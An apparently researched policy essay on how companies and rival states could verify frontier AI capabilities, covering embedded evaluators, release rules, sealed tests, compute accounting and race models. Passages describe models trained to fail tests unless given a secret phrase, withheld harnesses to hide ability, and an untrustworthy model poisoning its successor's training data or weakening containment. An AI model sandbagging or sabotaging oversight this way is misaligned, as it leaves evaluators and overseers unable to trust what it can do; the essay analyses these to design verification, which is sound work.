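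Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples of such information, and adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

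METR published its first large assessment under this kind of access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

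Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

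An earlier review had weaker formal terms, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The likely reason for the difference is that evaluators with deeper access see more that is worth protecting, so giving them better access does not automatically give everyone else better evidence.

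Evaluators can still publish conclusions that the company would not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out nearly four months after that date. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they may have improved as much in that time as they once did in seven or eight months.

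OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had agreed terms with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor may never see a model outside its scope, and a delayed finding may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

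Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR had free use of Anthropic's models but took no money from the company, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A law that guaranteed access would remove some of the pressure. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

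### Why a rival state may not believe the evaluators

Suppose an American official and a Chinese official both think there is a 0.30 probability that an American company is hiding a much stronger model. METR then reports that it found no such model. The American knows METR's staff and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that they would have found and reported a hidden model. The Chinese official thinks the company could have kept METR away from the model, or the US government could have told METR to say nothing, and so puts that probability at only 0.2. By the formula from the opening section, the report lowers the American's probability that the company is hiding a model to about 0.04, but the Chinese official's only to about 0.26.

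Publishing the evidence would help, but Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep "other AI developers" from catching up, and that includes Chinese developers. The details of a training method that would best convince a foreign expert are often the ones the expert's country could copy.

If Beijing expects an American evaluator to hide American strength, it will believe a finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace more readily than a finding that Anthropic has not. Embedded evaluators could therefore worry a rival more easily than reassure it.

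The IAEA deals with this partly by employing inspectors of many nationalities. But an American AI company could hardly give a Chinese engineer the access METR has without revealing much of what it wants to protect. Chinese companies would have the same objection to an American engineer.

### Waiting periods and compulsory release

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American law require embedded evaluators. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes one such limit, under which a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research.

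The wait would give evaluators time to examine a model before it helped produce another. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, although testing a single model should take less time than studying a whole company. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days with its own frontier models. Häggström (2026) criticizes this commitment as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

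Gould and Bostock use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) by about 126 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock consider the short delay a weakness because Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but it is an advantage if the aim is only to check models.

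But outsiders could not tell whether a company was waiting, because a model that sits unused for 60 days looks the same to them as one that thousands of researchers are using. The starting date is also uncertain, because a developer can keep adjusting a model for months and decide for itself when training has ended.

On 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment that would make part of the rule visible. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and could keep a model private indefinitely if they did not use it to develop others. Anthropic would have had to release Model 2, the unannounced model that wrote much of its software and training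 data in the summer of 2026, or stop using it for that work.

Without such a rule, Patel expects companies to release less of their best work. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and training on tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a company build a better model. New releases may also provoke the public and the government once AI starts replacing whole jobs. When progress is faster, the same delay in releasing a model hides more of that progress. If METR's estimate is right, a three-month lead at Anthropic now equals about six months of progress at the old pace.

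The main objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Determined users may get round the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the systems that monitor a model's reasoning may fail to detect it. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already think their companies' strongest models cannot be released safely.

Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are too weak for the public should trust the model even less to build its successor. An untrustworthy model could poison the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it, and the next model would have all the abilities people already fear, plus new ones. Patel also claims that before a company lets a model build another, it must already do everything needed to make the model safe for the public, and more.

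The reply is strong if the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, but weaker if the worry is that people will misuse it. A company can choose its staff, record what they do and limit the model to a few projects, whereas a public service has to withstand any criminal or foreign spy who opens an account. For example, even a perfectly obedient version of the models that found weaknesses in widely used encryption would be dangerous to release if strangers could trick it into repeating the work. A company could train such a model to refuse, but the refusals would have to be much more reliable for a public release than for use by a small team of its own mathematicians.

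Refusals also reduce what outsiders can learn from a release. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to develop their own AI. Outsiders could not then test the ability the rule is mainly about. They would still know that the model existed and could measure its other abilities, which would set a minimum for what the company could do.

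Even so, Patel's amendment would let a foreign government's own experts test the released model without asking the company or trusting an American organisation, which evaluators and confidential reports do not allow. The experts would still have to trust somebody's assurance that the company was not secretly using a stronger model. Embedded evaluators could check that by looking at which models the company's researchers were running.

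An American law would apply only to companies under American jurisdiction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China. Each side would then want to check the other's models.

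### Testing a model without revealing it

A state that tests a rival's model wants to be sure of the result without the rival having to reveal the model's parameters. The tester also needs to keep its questions secret, since a good set of questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks would reveal what its experts know. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting both sides with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this feature.

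In one possible test, the two governments agree on the program that will run it, and each inspects the program's code. The developer submits its model and the tester submits its questions, both encrypted. The chips decrypt them inside the locked environment and sign a statement containing the hash, or fingerprint, of the exact code and parameters they are running. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only the result.

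Testing an unreleased model requires disclosing very little information about it. A thousand pass-or-fail results fit into 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so the tester could not reconstruct the model from its results. The developer would learn nothing about the questions if the program running the test deleted them afterwards.

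Inspectors would check that the model is genuine by comparing its fingerprint with those of copies in use elsewhere. If the model serving the company's customers has the same fingerprint, the developer has not prepared a weaker one for the test.

The first obstacle is hardware security. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state, which might extract the keys or read the memory. Trust in the signed statement also depends on the manufacturer's key, so China would have to trust Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust Huawei. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre that both states have verified, with computing methods that keep each side's data private. No such data centre exists, and both states would need to inspect the equipment before installation and guard it afterwards.

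Better hardware would not improve the tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators can miss what a model does as an agent if they test it without its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman also believes a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In a cross-border test, the developer knows best which harness suits its model, but it has no reason to supply that harness if it wants to look weak.

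A developer could also train a model to fail certain questions unless they contained a secret phrase. The fingerprint would still match the copies in use, because staff would run the same model and type the phrase when they wanted its full abilities. Testers could train the model further inside the locked environment to see whether hidden abilities appeared, but the developer would have to agree, and the testers could still miss some.

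These problems matter most when a state wants to show that its model is weak, because it could show that the model is strong by publishing a proof, without any special data centre. An agreement to limit AI would depend on showing that a model *lacks* some ability. A failed test is especially poor evidence of that when the developer wants the model to fail.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both states trust could run the tests. It could follow up on suspicious answers as a human expert would, and report only its conclusion. But the states would first have to agree that this system was competent and that neither had tampered with it, which is much the same problem as checking the original model.

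### Showing that it is the strongest model

Even a perfect test of one model gives no information about another that the developer has kept back. Matching fingerprints would prove that the tested model is the one customers use, but they would not have revealed Model 2, which Anthropic's staff had while its customers were using a different, genuine model.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. This went well beyond testing public products, but a sceptical reader would want to know how anyone established that these were the most capable models.

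Evaluators inside a company have a good chance of discovering a hidden model that many people use, because staff talk about it and it appears in the company's tools. They are less likely to discover one that only a small team knows about. Suppose that 50 of a company's 3,000 staff know about a hidden model. If evaluators interviewed 15 randomly chosen staff, they would have only about a 22 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 50, and that person would still have to mention the model. If half the staff knew, the interviews would almost certainly reach several of them.

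Between rival states, inspectors would have to rely more on accounting for compute. They would check that the tested model's fingerprint matches that of the final copy saved in a declared training run, and that the developer did not have enough unexplained chip time for a larger run. If a developer had a million H100-equivalents, even accounting for 90 per cent of their time would leave enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations over six months, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of that developer's chip time.

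No embedded evaluator has published accounts of this kind. METR saw data on Anthropic's training compute and had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The check would have been a step towards a full account of the company's training runs.

Even complete accounts of chip use could leave some unreleased models undetected. After showing a model to inspectors, a developer can train it further on one subject, using a small fraction of the original compute. A state could also have stolen a model, in which case records from its own chips would show no training run. Inspectors could say that a developer had probably not trained a much larger model before a certain date, but they would have to repeat their work to say anything about the following month.

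Each of the four routes therefore suits a different doubt.

| Doubt | Route that answers it best | When the answer comes | Who could still be deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a company manage the risks of its in-house models? | Disclosure | Periodically, or when the company starts using a new model | The public, through redactions, and regulators, who rely on the company's account |
| Does the company have something much stronger than it sells? | Embedded evaluators | Weeks or months after they start work | The evaluators, if few staff know, and anyone who distrusts them |
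| Is a secret model helping to build its successor? | Patel's release rule, with evaluators checking that the company obeys it | Before the company may use the model for research | A foreign state that doubts the evaluators |
| What can this particular model do? | Public release, or a jointly trusted data centre if release is too dangerous | During the test | The tester, if the developer hides some of the model's abilities |
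| Is this the strongest model a rival state has? | A jointly trusted data centre combined with accounting for compute | Years away, and then only for a given date | Either state, through stolen models, undeclared chips or later training |

The United States could act on the first three doubts by itself, at least for its own companies. Acting on the last would need China's cooperation, which has barely begun. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use the hotline to tell the other about a dangerous model, but the other would still have no way to test the model.

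## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

In formal models of technology races, two developers who learn that they are nearly level may both neglect safety to get ahead, when they would have been more careful without knowing. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind the proposals for checking chips and models, which is that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other.

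### Why near-equals who see each other take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between zero and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

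A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At the maximum enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both take full precautions. Giving up 0.01 of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But because the team already has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same step would also raise the risk of disaster by half a percentage point, so the team would gain nothing.

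If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.70. The stronger team wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Weak teams take more risk in this case because they assume they are behind.

If both teams know both capabilities, those choices are no longer stable. The weaker team could cut its safety from 0.70 to 0.64 and win by 0.76 to 0.75. The stronger team would respond by cutting its safety, and the cuts would continue until the weaker team had no safety left and a score of 1.4. The stronger team would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to match that score, making the risk of disaster 90 per cent.

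A weaker team with a capability of 0.3 could never catch up. The stronger team could then take full precautions and still win, but only if it knew how far ahead it was.

| Capabilities | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

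Openness about capabilities is far more dangerous than secrecy when teams are nearly equal in capability, but only somewhat more dangerous on average. It can be safer when enmity (*e*) and the importance of skill (*µ*) are lower. For example, with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the average risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities and 42 per cent if they also know each other's.

AI companies test their own models constantly, so they can no longer be completely ignorant of their own capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that AI teams lacked this knowledge, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Governments can now influence only how much developers know about each other.

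### How much a small lead decides

In that model the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck affect the result. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

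where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

In this model, two states that know they are exactly equal, with maximum enmity, each choose a safety level of 2/*m* when *m* is 2 or more. The risk of disaster is 67 per cent when *m* is 6 and 90 per cent when it is 20. When *m* is below 2, luck mostly decides the race, and both states choose full safety because reducing it would improve their chances too little to be worth the danger.

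Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is never more dangerous when states know nobody's capability than when each knows only its own. Whether states should also know each other's depends on *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, this openness makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Openness stops weak states from taking risks to compete with rivals they could never beat, but it also lets closely matched states see how close they are, which raises the danger. The second effect is larger only when small leads are decisive.

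Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a state could not tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, American officials could forecast when a bomb would be ready. AI developers can predict fairly well what more compute will do for a model, which suggests a high *m*. But open-weight models have recently caught up with the best public models within months, so a small lead may not bring a lasting advantage.

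The danger is greater if the loser can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This version probably fits AI better, because the company in second place also trains and uses dangerous models.

There is little historical evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They also argue that the space race sped up because Sputnik showed the Americans that they had a close rival. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and building more missiles is not the same as neglecting the safety of each one.

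The model's reassuring prediction that a state will hold back once it knows it is far behind is also open to doubt. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that some laggards take risks instead of giving up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable, so the main concern is a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader.

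### Races in which rivals can respond

Each team in these models chooses its safety level once, so no team can reward another for holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research, with each ready to race if the other cheats.

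Secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down to the pace of safety research. If a firm can see only the models its rival has deployed, the rival can race unnoticed until it releases a new one. Suppose keeping to the pace of safety research means working at half speed. A firm that secretly works at full speed for six months then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work over a rival that keeps to that pace, before anyone can respond.

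The more dangerous racing is, the longer the delay the firms can tolerate. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by 49 per cent and cuts its rival's by 18 per cent, and that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. If racing carries a disaster risk below 10 per cent a year, pacing fails even with a very short delay, because racing is too profitable. If the risk is 20 per cent or more, pacing can last however long the delay is. Between those levels, the firms can tolerate a delay of about six months if the risk is 11 per cent, and about three years if it is 15 per cent.

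Transparency helps in this model because it lets a firm punish cheating sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but evaluators would not remove it. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out nearly four months later. Transparency also does not guarantee restraint, because two firms that each expect the other to race will both race however much they can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, poor monitoring of who has stopped can turn the race into a war of attrition.

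Knowing the size of the gap may also help rivals make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Rivals who badly misjudge the gap could miss a pact that would have worked.

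### What inspection gives away

Even when both sides would benefit from knowing more, inspection may put their security at too much risk. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

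The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship being built. Limits on military aircraft would have needed inspectors, since civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few war supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

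Coe and Vaynman also argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, not because he wanted to keep Iran guessing. They note that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. This fear explains well why he resisted inspections of palaces and security offices. Their claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off is less convincing, because Iraq did open its sites in late 2002 and the United States invaded before the inspectors had finished.

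*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to AI, along with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how closely the technology is tied to a country's other activities. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets from each inspection when the technology is widely used elsewhere in the country. A missile silo is easy to inspect on both counts, while a fermenter that could make beer, vaccines or germ weapons is hard.

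Data centres are easier to find than fermenters, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence. Daley notes that inspectors who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national-security work.

The trade-off is worse for a model's weights than for a weapon such as a missile, because an inspector who copies the weights has the capability itself. Even an inspector who copied nothing might find ways to make the model fail, which would help in attacking any system that relied on it.

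The main reply is that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without seeing everything else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best precedent. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In much the same way, a sealed test would release a model's score without revealing its weights.

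Such methods reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could protect secrets from a hostile state. A long series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them. A state that fears this may restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further inspections.

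Governments have to judge how much uncertainty is acceptable, because no instrument can measure that. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

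### Mistaken beliefs and accurate ones

The two-team example also shows what happens when the stronger team misjudges its rival. In the table, the stronger team has a capability of 1.5, enmity is at its maximum, and the weaker team knows everything, including the stronger team's mistake.

| Weaker team's true capability | What the stronger team believes | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
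| 1.4 | 1.4 | Stronger team | 90% |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | Weaker team | About 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Stronger team | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | Stronger team | 90% |

A team that overestimates a distant rival takes a 90 per cent risk unnecessarily. The Manhattan Project is a partial example. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it had he known the Germans would fail to build one. But better information did not slow the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

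In the table, underestimating a close rival makes the race safer, because the stronger team takes full precautions and the weaker one needs to give up only a little safety to win. No government would choose to make this mistake, since doing so would lose it the race. A government that underestimates its rival may also overreact when it discovers the truth. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until Sputnik, and the hurried launch attempt that followed in December 1957 failed.

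Accurate knowledge of a rival's capability does the most harm when rivals are nearly equal, small leads are decisive and neither side can hold the other to an agreement. Race models may overstate this harm relative to the harm of misjudging a rival, because they leave out much of what misjudgment can cause, such as an invasion over weapons that do not exist or a failure to defend against real ones.

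The danger also depends on what a check reveals. Detailed test scores would show two close rivals exactly how small the gap was. A report on whether each had stayed below an agreed limit would reveal much less about the gap but would still let each side respond if the other broke the agreement.
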